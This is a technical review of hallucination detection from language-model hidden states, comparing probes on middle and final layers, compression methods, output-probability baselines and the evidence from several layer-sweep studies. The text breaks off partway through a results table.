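# Detecting hallucination from compressed hidden states, and when this beats last-layer classifiers

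## Hidden states, probes and the meanings of "last-layer classifier"

Hallucination is language model output that is false or has no support in the documents the model was meant to draw on. One way to detect it uses the model's internal activations instead of the finished text. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token, every layer produces a long vector of numbers. A small classifier fitted to these vectors can estimate the probability that an answer is wrong. The model computes the vectors anyway, so the check adds little computation. A well-known alternative is to sample several answers and measure how far they disagree, which takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, according to earlier work cited in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026).

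Many papers claim that a classifier on the middle layers, often using a compressed version of the hidden state, beats "the last layer". How much such a result means depends on which methods the paper compared, because the literature uses "last-layer" and "output-based" for three quite different detectors, and "compressed" for three different operations.

### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, begins by looking up a vector for each token of its input. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in several of the 7-billion-parameter models common in this research. As CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, describe it, a layer consists of two additions. An attention step computes a vector from the current token and the tokens before it, and adds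 the result to the token's own vector. A feed-forward step computes another vector from that sum and adds it as well. For layer ℓ:

a_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1) of this token and all earlier ones)

h_ℓ = a_ℓ + feedforward_ℓ(a_ℓ)

The vector h_ℓ is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ. It has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B, and between 2,048 and 5,120 in the Qwen2.5 models that Rathmayr and colleagues used. Each layer adds to the vector without changing its number of entries, so the same kind of classifier fits at any depth. Because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, a token's hidden state doesn't depend on the text after it.

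The last layer L is followed by the output projection, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the final hidden state gives one score, or logit, per token: z = W·h_L (most models rescale h_L first). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the input is "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations exist, with logits of 3 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model emits one of the three, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

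### What counts as a hallucination

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of hallucination: factuality hallucination, where the text conflicts with the facts or invents them, and faithfulness hallucination, where it departs from the prompt, the supplied context or its own logic. Studies of question answering mostly concern factuality. Studies of summarization and of retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from passages fetched for it, concern faithfulness. A true statement can still be a faithfulness hallucination if the source does not contain it. CH-Wang and colleagues give the example of a story in which a man can now afford to buy his wife a Nubian goat, and a summary that correctly adds that Nubian goats are a British breed.

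The easiest way to label answers in question answering is string comparison, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, label answers to TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, this way. String matching can mark a correct answer wrong when its wording differs from the reference, so some studies have a second language model judge correctness, which introduces that model's biases and takes more compute.

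Researchers mostly pay people to label unsupported claims. RAGTruth contains close to 18,000 responses from six models, and its annotators marked the unsupported words in each one. Rathmayr and colleagues reduce these marks to one label per response, counting it as hallucinated if any span is unsupported. CH-Wang and colleagues had three annotators mark the smallest spans that would need changing, and counted a token as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it. Their annotators agreed only moderately on whether a response contained any hallucination (Fleiss's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 at full agreement, was between 0.39 and 0.55). Noise in such labels also makes detectors' scores noisy, which is reason enough to be somewhat suspicious of small differences between two detectors.

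### Probes and where they come from

A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a model whose own weights stay frozen. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w a vector of learned weights of the same length, b a learned constant and p the estimated probability of hallucination. The probe returns 0.5 when w·h + b is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2. Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability the probe assigns to the training labels, usually with regularization, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorizing the training set. The vector w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a state lies.

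Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and found that probes on deeper layers predicted the image class better. In ResNet-50, the error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, since each computes its output from the one before, but they make the class easier for a linear rule to extract. This improvement is expected when the probe predicts the labels the network was trained on, because training directly optimizes the last layer to make those labels separable. A language model's last layer is trained to predict the next token rather than whether a sentence is true, so the image result gives no reason to expect the last layer to be the best place to detect hallucination.

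*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) applied probes to true and false statements. Its method, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), replaces the logistic formula with a small multilayer network. The hidden state passes through three internal layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and sets negative results to zero. A sigmoid then turns the last 64 values into a probability. This network can learn curved boundaries, which a logistic probe cannot, but it has about 1.09 million weights for a 4,096-entry hidden state, compared with 4,097 for the logistic probe.

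Azaria and Mitchell took their 6,084 statements from tables of cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, and from a set of scientific facts. They made false statements by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that the classifier could not succeed by learning a subject's vocabulary. They tried layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last in two 32-layer models. Layer 20 did best in OPT-6.7b and layer 16 in Llama-2-7B. Later studies, including *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), have fitted a probe at every layer.

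Azaria and Mitchell also tested whether their network was memorizing its training data. Its accuracy on that data was 86.4% with the real labels and 62.5% with randomly shuffled ones, and they concluded that it lacked the capacity to overfit completely. That seems too strong, since a million weights are enough to memorize the labels of about 5,000 sentences, and the lower accuracy may reflect training for only five passes through the data. The gap between the two accuracies is still good evidence that the hidden states carry a real pattern.

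### Scoring a detector

Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose a probe gives three hallucinated answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three correct answers' scores, while the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5.

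AUROC measures only ranking. Halving all six scores leaves it at 0.78, but a rule that flags everything above 0.5 would then flag nothing. Real detectors can also rank differently by AUROC than by performance at a fixed threshold. On RAGTruth, the best probe of Rathmayr and colleagues has a higher AUROC than LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported spans (0.894 against 0.864), but a lower F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 (0.763 against 0.792). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that get flagged).

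### Three baselines under one name

A final-layer probe applies one of the classifiers above to h_L. It sees the whole vector and learns its own weights from labelled examples.

An output-probability score uses no labels and no learned weights. It starts from the probabilities that come out of the softmax and condenses them into a number. Perplexity is the most common. For an answer of n tokens y_1 to y_n it is

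exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(y_j | everything before y_j) ),

the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a perplexity of about 1.41; certainty at every step would give 1. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary at each step, whichever token it then emits.

To get a stated verdict, one shows the model a question and an answer, then either reads the probability it gives to the word "True" (the P(True) method) or asks it to write a confidence between 0 and 100. This takes another run of the model on a new prompt, and the result depends heavily on how well the model handles such prompts.

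Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on OPT-6.7b includes all three, as well as a probe on layer 20. Half of the test sentences are true, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Detector | What it uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 20 | hidden state, labels from other topics | 71.0% |
| Final-layer probe | last hidden state, labels from other topics | 64.5% |
| Sentence probability | whether the sentence is likelier after "It is true that" or after "It is false that" | 55.9% |
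| Stated verdict | probabilities of "true" and "false" after three or five solved examples | 53.7% |

The layer-20 probe beats the verdict by 17 points, the probability score by 15 and the final-layer probe by 6.5. Only the last gap is evidence about layers, because both probes were trained on labelled data. The verdict and the probability score were not, so the other two gaps also include the effect of that training. A middle-layer probe beating perplexity therefore shows that probing works, but may not be evidence about depth. Isolating the effect of the layer requires changing only the layer while keeping the classifier, token position and training examples fixed.

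Sentence probability performs poorly because the product of token probabilities falls with every added word, and falls further when the word is rare. OPT-6.7b gave the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the shorter, false sentence "Humans don't need water" about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Perplexity corrects for length but not for rare words.

The ranking of the baselines changes from one study to another. CH-Wang and colleagues found that length-normalized log-probability reached an F1 of 0.64 on news summaries, about level with ChatGPT's verdict at 0.63, and 0.81 against 0.74 on dialogue. The dialogue score is less impressive than it looks, because 70% of those responses contained a hallucination and random guessing weighted to maximize F1 scores 0.79. Stated verdicts vary even more. Rathmayr and colleagues asked four models whether any part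 of a response lacked support and got AUROCs from 0.418, which is worse than guessing, to 0.728, while probes on the same models reached 0.879 to 0.894. But in Kang and colleagues' tests on long biographies written by Llama-3-8B, verbalized confidence beat SAPLMA, 0.698 to 0.651. And when Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a set of sentences written by OPT-6.7b, its verdicts were right 84.4% of the time, well above any of their probes on OPT. Part of the probe's lead over the verdict in the table is therefore due to a 2022 base model being poor at answering questions about truth.

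Even baselines called SAPLMA use different layers. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes the final hidden state as the common choice and adds versions for a middle and an upper-middle layer. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the name for a classifier on whichever layer had the highest AUROC on held-out development data. A new method reported to beat SAPLMA may therefore have beaten either a final-layer probe or a well-chosen middle-layer one.

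### Three meanings of "compressed"

The most literal kind of compression shortens the hidden state before fitting the probe. Alain and Bengio suggested this for layers with millions of features, either by keeping a random subset or by pooling neighbouring values. The usual method now is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. Rathmayr and colleagues use it to reduce hidden states to 512 dimensions, and *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reduces them to between 97 and 184. With a logistic probe, the trained detector is still an ordinary probe on the full hidden state, because both steps are linear and combine into a single weight vector of the original length. The compression only restricts which weight vectors training can reach. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe has 513 free parameters, while a probe on the full hidden state of their largest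 model would have 5,121.

A learned bottleneck compresses the vector inside the classifier, which learns the compression during training. SAPLMA's network, for example, reduces 4,096 numbers to 64 before classifying. Because training uses the labels, which helps determine what is kept, a bottleneck can keep a direction that separates true from false even if hidden states barely vary along it, whereas principal component analysis would discard that direction.

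Other methods reduce the vector to one or a few summary numbers. The Mahalanobis distance, (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), measures how far a hidden state h lies from the mean μ of a reference set with covariance Σ. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference set varies little. EigenScore takes a middle-layer hidden state from each of several sampled answers to one question, computes the covariance of these states and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. The score is high when the answers scatter. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, Kang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.711 for EigenScore and 0.850 for SAPLMA. SAPLMA also learned from labels, which EigenScore did not, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using summary numbers.

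Averaging hidden states over tokens does not shorten the vector. The simplest detector in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) averages over all tokens and all layers, which discards a lot of information, but its classifier still receives a full-length vector.

### Where the text comes from, and which token to read

In the paired-example setting, a dataset supplies both correct and hallucinated texts, and the model only reads them. Lee and colleagues use this setting, with datasets such as TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HaluEval (dialogue responses with and without hallucinations), and they state that their conclusions hold for it. The setting gives clean labels and balanced classes, but whoever produced the false texts may have left other traces in them, which a probe could learn instead. Lee and colleagues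 checked answer length, the most obvious such trace, and found that it alone gives an AUROC of at most 0.61 on their data, far below that of their probes.

In the free-generation setting, which a deployed detector would face, the model writes its own answers, and people or programs label them afterwards. Mrykhin and Malykh's probes on Qwen3 models use this setting, as does the part of CH-Wang and colleagues' study with model-written responses. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that feeding a prompt and its finished answer back into the model reproduces the hidden states it had while writing, so how the states are obtained doesn't prevent a comparison of the two settings. The text does differ, and this can greatly affect a probe's performance. A probe that CH-Wang and colleagues trained on model-written news summaries had an F1 of 0.75 on other such summaries and 0.17 on summaries that people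 had edited to contain errors.

Azaria and Mitchell saw this in 2023 when they trained on their table-made sentences and tested on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Layer 20 lost its lead, with 60.3% accuracy against 63.6% for layer 28 and 61.9% for the last layer. They had no explanation. Layer 28 gave only about four more correct answers than the last layer, so the exact order means little, although they call layer 28's lead statistically significant. Layer 20's loss of its earlier advantage is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason to check which setting any middle-layer result comes from.

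Rathmayr and colleagues' setup falls between the two. Six models generated the responses in RAGTruth as ordinary answers, and a seventh model processes those responses to produce the hidden states.

A study also has to choose which tokens to probe. A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, can only estimate whether the model tends to get this sort of question wrong, so it gives the same score to every answer the model might sample. A probe at the end of the answer can use information about the answer too. Lee and colleagues use the very last token, and Mrykhin and Malykh use the second-last. Rathmayr and colleagues average over all tokens of the response but leave out those of the source passages, because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage share them. CH-Wang and colleagues also score each token separately, so they can identify the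 unsupported words.

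## Measured differences between middle-layer and last-layer probes

Lee and colleagues compared layers with everything else held fixed, on three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets: 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 dialogue responses from HaluEval, and 5,848 examples from FaithDial, a collection of information-seeking dialogues. In all nine combinations, they rescaled every entry of the last token's hidden state to the same mean and spread, so that the penalty on large weights would treat all entries alike, and then fitted a logistic regression in the paired-example setting. They scored each probe by five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the examples after training on the rest.

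### One probe at different depths

These are Lee and colleagues' AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Layer read | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Halfway | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Random | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
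| Oracle (best after seeing all scores) | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

Moving the probe from the last layer to the halfway layer raises the mean from 0.918 to 0.941. In terms of pairs, the last-layer probe ranks a correct text above a hallucinated one 8.2% of the time and the halfway probe 5.9% of the time, so a little over a quarter of the ranking errors disappear. (The three last-layer figures actually average 0.916, so the true gap may be slightly larger.)

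On average, the last layer performs the same as a layer picked at random. On the two dialogue datasets, even the layer a quarter of the way up beats it, but on TruthfulQA that early layer is by far the worst choice.

The best layer was between 12 and 14 in Llama and between 14 and 16 in Mistral, which both have 32 layers. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, it was layer 18 on all three datasets.

### What picking the best layer afterwards adds

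The oracle layer beat the last layer by 0.034 on average, and the difference was statistically significant in all nine combinations. But the last layer is one of the candidates, so the oracle cannot score below it. Even if every layer were equally good, chance differences between their scores would produce a gap in the oracle's favour.

Lee and colleagues' halfway layer, which is chosen without using any scores, accounts for 0.023 of the apparent 0.034 gap. Getting the other 0.011, about a third, requires comparing layers on labelled data. That part isn't necessarily luck. If it were, the best layer should vary between datasets, but in Qwen it was layer 18 each time, four layers above halfway. LayerMix, Lee and colleagues' method of averaging probes from layers chosen on training data alone, also matches the oracle.

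They checked whether their estimates were too optimistic by repeating the whole procedure with a second cross-validation inside the first, so that they never scored an example with layers chosen using that example. The estimates moved by at most 0.010, which is nearly as large as the 0.011 in question. The oracle's lead over the halfway layer was significant in six of the nine combinations.

### How the penalty changes the gap

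Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the kind Lee and colleagues used, picks the weights w that minimize

½ · Σ w_i² + C · Σ (log loss on each training example).

A small C means a strong penalty. The penalty matters a great deal here because the probe can have more parameters than training examples. With TruthfulQA, each round of cross-validation trains on about 3,300 examples, while a probe on Llama or Mistral has 4,097 parameters. A linear probe of this size can fit practically any labelling of the training set, including any wrong labels. Many different weight vectors then classify the training data perfectly, and the penalty largely determines which one the probe learns.

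Lee and colleagues compared C = 1 with C = 0.001 on instruction-tuned versions of the models, which developers have trained further to follow requests:

| Layer read | Weak penalty (C = 1) | Strong penalty (C = 0.001) | Gain from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.889 | 0.921 | 0.032 |
| Oracle | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.022 |
| Gain from the layer | 0.046 | 0.036 | |

Strengthening the penalty improves the last-layer probe nearly as much as changing the layer does. It also narrows the gap between the layers, because the last layer gains more from it. A paper that compared its own tuned middle-layer probe with an untuned last-layer baseline would report an improvement of 0.068, but only 0.036 would remain if both had the stronger penalty. Conversely, a tuned last-layer probe scores within 0.014 of an untuned probe on the best layer.

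Lee and colleagues label the last-layer row in their table "SEP", after the semantic entropy probes described below. Training those probes requires sampled answers, which the paired-example setting doesn't have, so the row appears to show results for an ordinary last-layer logistic probe.

The gap also appears with nonlinear classifiers. A small neural network scored 0.908 on the last layer and 0.950 on the oracle layer, a difference of 0.042, which widened to 0.055 when principal component analysis first cut the states to 64 dimensions. But a poorly regularized network can lose the whole benefit of using the better layer. On the base models, SAPLMA's network reached only 0.919 on the oracle layer, no better than logistic regression on the last layer. A different network reached 0.952 on the same oracle layer. It had 256 internal units and was regularized with dropout, which switches off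 a random share of the units at each training step.

### When a second model reads the answer

Rathmayr and colleagues found a larger difference between layers in a setup with longer texts. Their reading model, which they call the observer, processes the retrieved passages, the question and the finished response as plain text in one pass, without generating anything. Because the observer needs only the text, the method can also be applied to responses from commercial models whose hidden states outsiders cannot access.

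They used four observers. For each, they tried seven layers in the upper half of the stack, with five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 of the training responses. They also compared averaging over the response with reading a single token:

| What the probe reads | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response, selected layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
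| Average over the response, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last token, at its own best layer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last prompt token, at its own best layer | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

Probing the final layer rather than a middle layer lowers performance by 0.054 to 0.078, around twice the corresponding gap in Lee and colleagues' study. Probing one token instead of averaging over tokens lowers it by 0.100 to 0.123, even though the single-token probe uses its own best layer. Averaging scored higher at all 28 combinations of layer and observer, by at least 0.070. A paper that replaces a last-token, last-layer probe with an averaged, middle-layer one may credit the improvement to depth, but on these figures more than half of it could come from the averaging.

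A probe on the last prompt token does so badly because it must give the same score to all six models' responses to a prompt, whether or not they are faithful.

Averaging isn't always better, though. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of condensing the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, and using the last token alone scored 1.1 to 2.3 AUROC points higher than averaging or taking the maximum over tokens. The length of the text may explain the difference. A trivia answer is a few tokens long, but an unsupported phrase in a RAGTruth response can be anywhere in several sentences, and the final token may retain little information about it.

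Rathmayr and colleagues' layer sweep left out the lower half of each model's layers. In Llama, the selected layer was the earliest they tested, so an even earlier one might do better. They also selected the layer using the same results they used for the comparison, which could exaggerate its advantage. This is a minor problem because, with 5,000 examples, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.78 is about 0.007, far smaller than the measured gap.

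The third limit, overfitting, may be more serious. The scores in the sweep are well below the 0.879 to 0.894 of the finished probes, which trained on three times as many responses. At the selected layers, tuning the penalty of an uncompressed probe raised its test-set AUROC from 0.786–0.851 to 0.886–0.900. The sweep used the same penalty at every layer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the last layer gained most from a stronger penalty. If the same is true here, the measured difference of 0.054 to 0.078 overstates the difference between well-tuned probes.

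### Sweeps on generated answers and quantized models

In Bhatnagar and colleagues' free-generation experiments, the model answered each question once, and GPT-4o judged the answer against the reference. Their detector is a small transformer with 4 to 30 million weights, considerably larger than a logistic probe. They trained one for every layer of Qwen2.5-7B on WebQuestions, a dataset of questions about named entities. AUROC rose with depth, with minor fluctuations, to 0.877 near layer 20 of 28, then declined gradually towards the output. The peak came near layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and near layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, whose scores fluctuated noticeably between layers.

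In all three models, scores peak before the final layer, which extends Lee and colleagues' finding to answers that the model wrote itself. Gemma's peak is at 80% of the depth, however, which is late for a middle layer. Bhatnagar and colleagues plot the final-layer scores but don't report the numbers, so the sweep gives the location of the peak more precisely than the difference between the peak and final-layer scores. Their main results also use the best layer for each combination of method, model and dataset, so they include some of the same selection effect as an oracle.

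Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested linear probes across the layers of three instruction-tuned models (Llama, Mistral and Qwen), with weights compressed to 4 bits so that the models can run on a consumer graphics card. The study paired true and false texts from TruthfulQA, the question-answering part of HaluEval, FEVER (claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes) and a synthetic set of simple facts. On the first three datasets, the best probe was between layers 13 and 18 in Llama and Mistral, and at layer 19 or 20 in Qwen. Its AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.998. Performance rose through the early layers, levelled off and fell slightly near the output.

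The size of that fall is hard to judge because the results table gives a final-layer probe score for only one of the study's twelve combinations of model and dataset, Llama on the synthetic facts. The final layer scores highest there, with an AUROC of 1.00. Several late layers score about the same on this easy dataset, so the final layer's lead means little, but the result also gives no evidence of a drop at the final layer.

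The sample is also small. Each dataset has 400 items, and Aiersilan picked the best layer using a test set of 80 of them. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.91 from 40 true and 40 false items is about 0.034. If 33 equally good candidates (the input vectors and 32 layers) had independent errors of that size, the winner's AUROC would be overstated by about 0.07. Because all layers are tested on the same 80 items, their errors are largely correlated and the real excess must be much smaller. Still, differences of a few hundredths between layers are uncertain. Aiersilan estimates that fixing one layer per model in advance would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02, which is less than one standard error.

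Four of the sweeps include the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and their similar results make them more convincing together than separately. Lee and colleagues found layer 18 best, Aiersilan found 19 or 20 best for the linear probe on natural text, and Bhatnagar and colleagues found a peak near 20. Rathmayr and colleagues selected the twelfth layer from the end, which is 16 or 17 depending on how one counts. The studies used different texts, labels and classifiers, but all four results fall between roughly 57% and 71% of the way up, so for this model at least, the best layer is somewhat above the middle.

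### Evidence for later layers

Some detectors read layers much closer to the output. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled each entity in long answers as supported or not, and the probe learned to score every token. By default, the probe reads the layer at 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear version reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy (explained below) adapted to long text.

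A late layer can clearly support a good detector, but beating a score that needs no labels is not evidence about which depth works best. Obeso and colleagues may have chosen such a late layer partly for a practical reason. They also trained a stronger version of the detector that adds small trainable adapters to every layer below the probe, and placing the probe near the top leaves more layers for the adapters to change.

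Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, adopted the same 95% default for a nonlinear token-level probe, then searched for a better layer. They tried three random layers and five more chosen using a statistical model of the earlier results. They selected layer 22 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, well below the default. For Qwen2.5-7B they selected "layer 29", but that model has 28 layers, so the number makes sense only if the input vectors count as the first layer. In that case, they selected the last layer.

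Layer 22 is later than layers 12 to 17, which Lee and colleagues and Aiersilan found best for Llama-3.1-8B on natural text, so detecting invented entities token by token may favour somewhat later layers. The search is weak evidence for this, though, because it ran only eight trials and because Liang and Wang maximize detection performance minus an estimate of how much the probe disturbs the language model. In their formula, this estimate grows with the separation between real and hallucinated states at a layer, so the search partly penalizes the layers where hallucinations are easiest to detect.

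The more interesting exception is *Semantic Entropy Probes*, because Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train the probes on a different target. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. To compute it, they sample ten answers, use a separate language model to find which ones imply each other, group those together, and take the entropy of the groups' shares, −Σ p·log p. If eight answers say Paris and two say Lyon, the entropy is −(0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2), or about 0.50. It is 0 when all ten agree and about 2.30 when they all differ. A threshold labels the entropy high or low, so nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. A logistic regression then learns to predict that label from the hidden state of a single answer.

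Kossen and colleagues probe the hidden state at either the last token of the prompt or the second-last token of the response. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, the Kossen study reports that late layers work best. That study predicts a different target from the middle-layer studies, and it also differs from some of them in token position and setting.

Token position is an unlikely explanation, because Lee et al. and Aiersilan also read a single token at the end of the text and both found that middle layers worked best.

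The free-generation setting doesn't explain it well either. It seemed to matter in Azaria and Mitchell's early experiment, where the middle layer no longer did best on model-written sentences, but they had trained those probes on sentences generated from tables. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained and tested on model-written answers, and probe performance still peaked before the last layer. For Llama-2-7B, which Kossen and colleagues also tested on short factual questions, the peak came at layer 14 of 32.

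That leaves the target as the most plausible explanation, although the classifiers and datasets also differ. Semantic entropy is a property of the model's distribution over answers, which the model finishes computing in the late layers. Correctness also depends on the world, and a model can be consistently wrong. A direct test would train two probes on the same hidden states at every layer, one to predict semantic entropy and one to predict correctness, and compare the layers where each performs best. Kossen and colleagues' design could support this test because it includes probes trained on correctness labels as a baseline.

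## What the output projection keeps and what it loses

A common explanation for the advantage of middle layers is that they hold signs of uncertainty which the output projection discards. Bhatnagar and colleagues state it most clearly: a model may have internal features related to confidence, but it drops them in its last few layers because predicting the next token doesn't require them. The explanation combines three claims:

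- Middle layers contain information that predicts errors.
- Later layers make this information harder to read.
- The projection to tokens causes the loss.

The layer sweeps are good evidence that middle layers predict errors, and reasonable evidence that errors become harder to predict from layers near the output. They don't test the claim about the output projection, which is the weakest part of the explanation.

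### Lost information and information that is hard to read

The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, limits what a later layer can contain. If a procedure computes Z from Y alone, then Z cannot reveal more about some other quantity X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be whether the answer is wrong, Y the hidden states of all tokens after layer 16, and Z the hidden states of all tokens after layer 17. Layer 17's only input is the output of layer 16, so Z can't contain more information about X than Y does.

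A single token's state can gain information from other tokens through attention. For example, before the first layer, the vector for the full stop in "The capital of Australia is Sydney." is the same as it would be after "Canberra", so it contains nothing about the error. It can contain information about the error once attention has added material from "Australia" and "Sydney". Most detectors use one token's state or an average over several, so the inequality doesn't prevent them from improving with depth.

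The inequality also applies to all the information in a vector, whereas a probe uses only what a simple rule can extract. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, a and p, each either 1 or −1, and p is −1 exactly when the answer is wrong. A linear probe that reads p has an AUROC of 1. If the next layer replaces p with a·p, it loses no information, because multiplying a·p by a gives back p. But if a is 1 half the time for both correct and wrong answers, no weighted sum of a and a·p separates the two groups, and the linear probe's AUROC falls to 0.5.

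*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a reason to think that real models lose very little information. It argues that different prompts produce different hidden states, and it presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from those states. If the last token's final state identifies the whole text, then in principle it contains everything a middle-layer probe reads, because anyone with the model's weights could run the text through again and recompute every middle layer. Some layers can still be more useful than others, since exact recovery can depend on differences far too small for a probe to learn from a few thousand examples. The claim about later layers should therefore be about how easy the information is to read, because a drop in AUROC can't show that the information is gone.

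### The final hidden state comes before the projection

A final-layer probe reads h_L, before the output projection is applied, so the projection cannot have removed anything from the probe's input. The projection itself therefore does not cause the gaps that Lee and colleagues and Rathmayr and colleagues measured between middle-layer and final-layer probes.

Training might remove information from the last layer that the middle layers keep. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe attention as the only step in which one token's hidden state can draw on another's. No layer follows the last one, so no attention head takes h_L as input, and h_L is used only to predict the next token. Later tokens can also draw on a middle-layer state. A feature such as "this claim is doubtful" could help a model choose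 its words several tokens later, which would favor keeping the feature readable in the middle layers but not in the last one.

This argument is an inference from the architecture, and there is little direct evidence for it. *PARALLAX* (2026) gives much the same reason, that "final layers are dominated by next-token prediction", for reading four layers between 60% and 85% of the way up the model, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Following one model through training would be more informative. If the pressure to predict tokens causes the last layer's deficit, that deficit should grow as the model gets better at prediction.

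If the final layer only rearranged the information, as in the example with a and p, a more flexible classifier might recover it. Lee and colleagues tried a small neural network, but the last layer still trailed the best layer by about as much as with logistic regression. They trained the network on only a few thousand to twenty thousand examples, though, so the result doesn't rule out a more complicated rearrangement.

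### From thousands of numbers to one

Three operations turn h_L into probabilities, and each of them discards very little. The final normalization, which rescales h_L, removes the vector's length. In one common version, LayerNorm, it also removes the average of the entries. Multiplication by the matrix W then produces far more numbers than it started with: in GPT-2, 50,257 logits from a hidden state of 768 entries. Unless W sends some direction exactly to zero, the logits determine the normalized state completely, and least squares recovers it:

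h = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ z

Liang and colleagues note that researchers often assume that W has full rank. The softmax removes any amount common to all the logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The complete list of next-token probabilities therefore determines the final hidden state except for two or three numbers out of thousands.

An output-probability score reduces that list to one number. Entropy, for example, doesn't depend on which token has which probability. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.84 and Sydney 0.11, swapping the two leaves the entropy unchanged. A detector with access to all the logits could distinguish these cases, but one given only the entropy could not.

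Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much survives at each stage, using models that accept images. They showed a model a computer-generated scene, asked whether it contained some object, and requested a one-word reply. They then trained linear probes to predict facts about the scene from the hidden states and from different numbers of logits. The question might mention a blue sphere, for example, while the probe predicts how many other objects are present. These are their results for Llama-3.2-11B:

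| What the probe reads | Image noise (error) | Object's colour (accuracy) | Object's shape (accuracy) | Number of other objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
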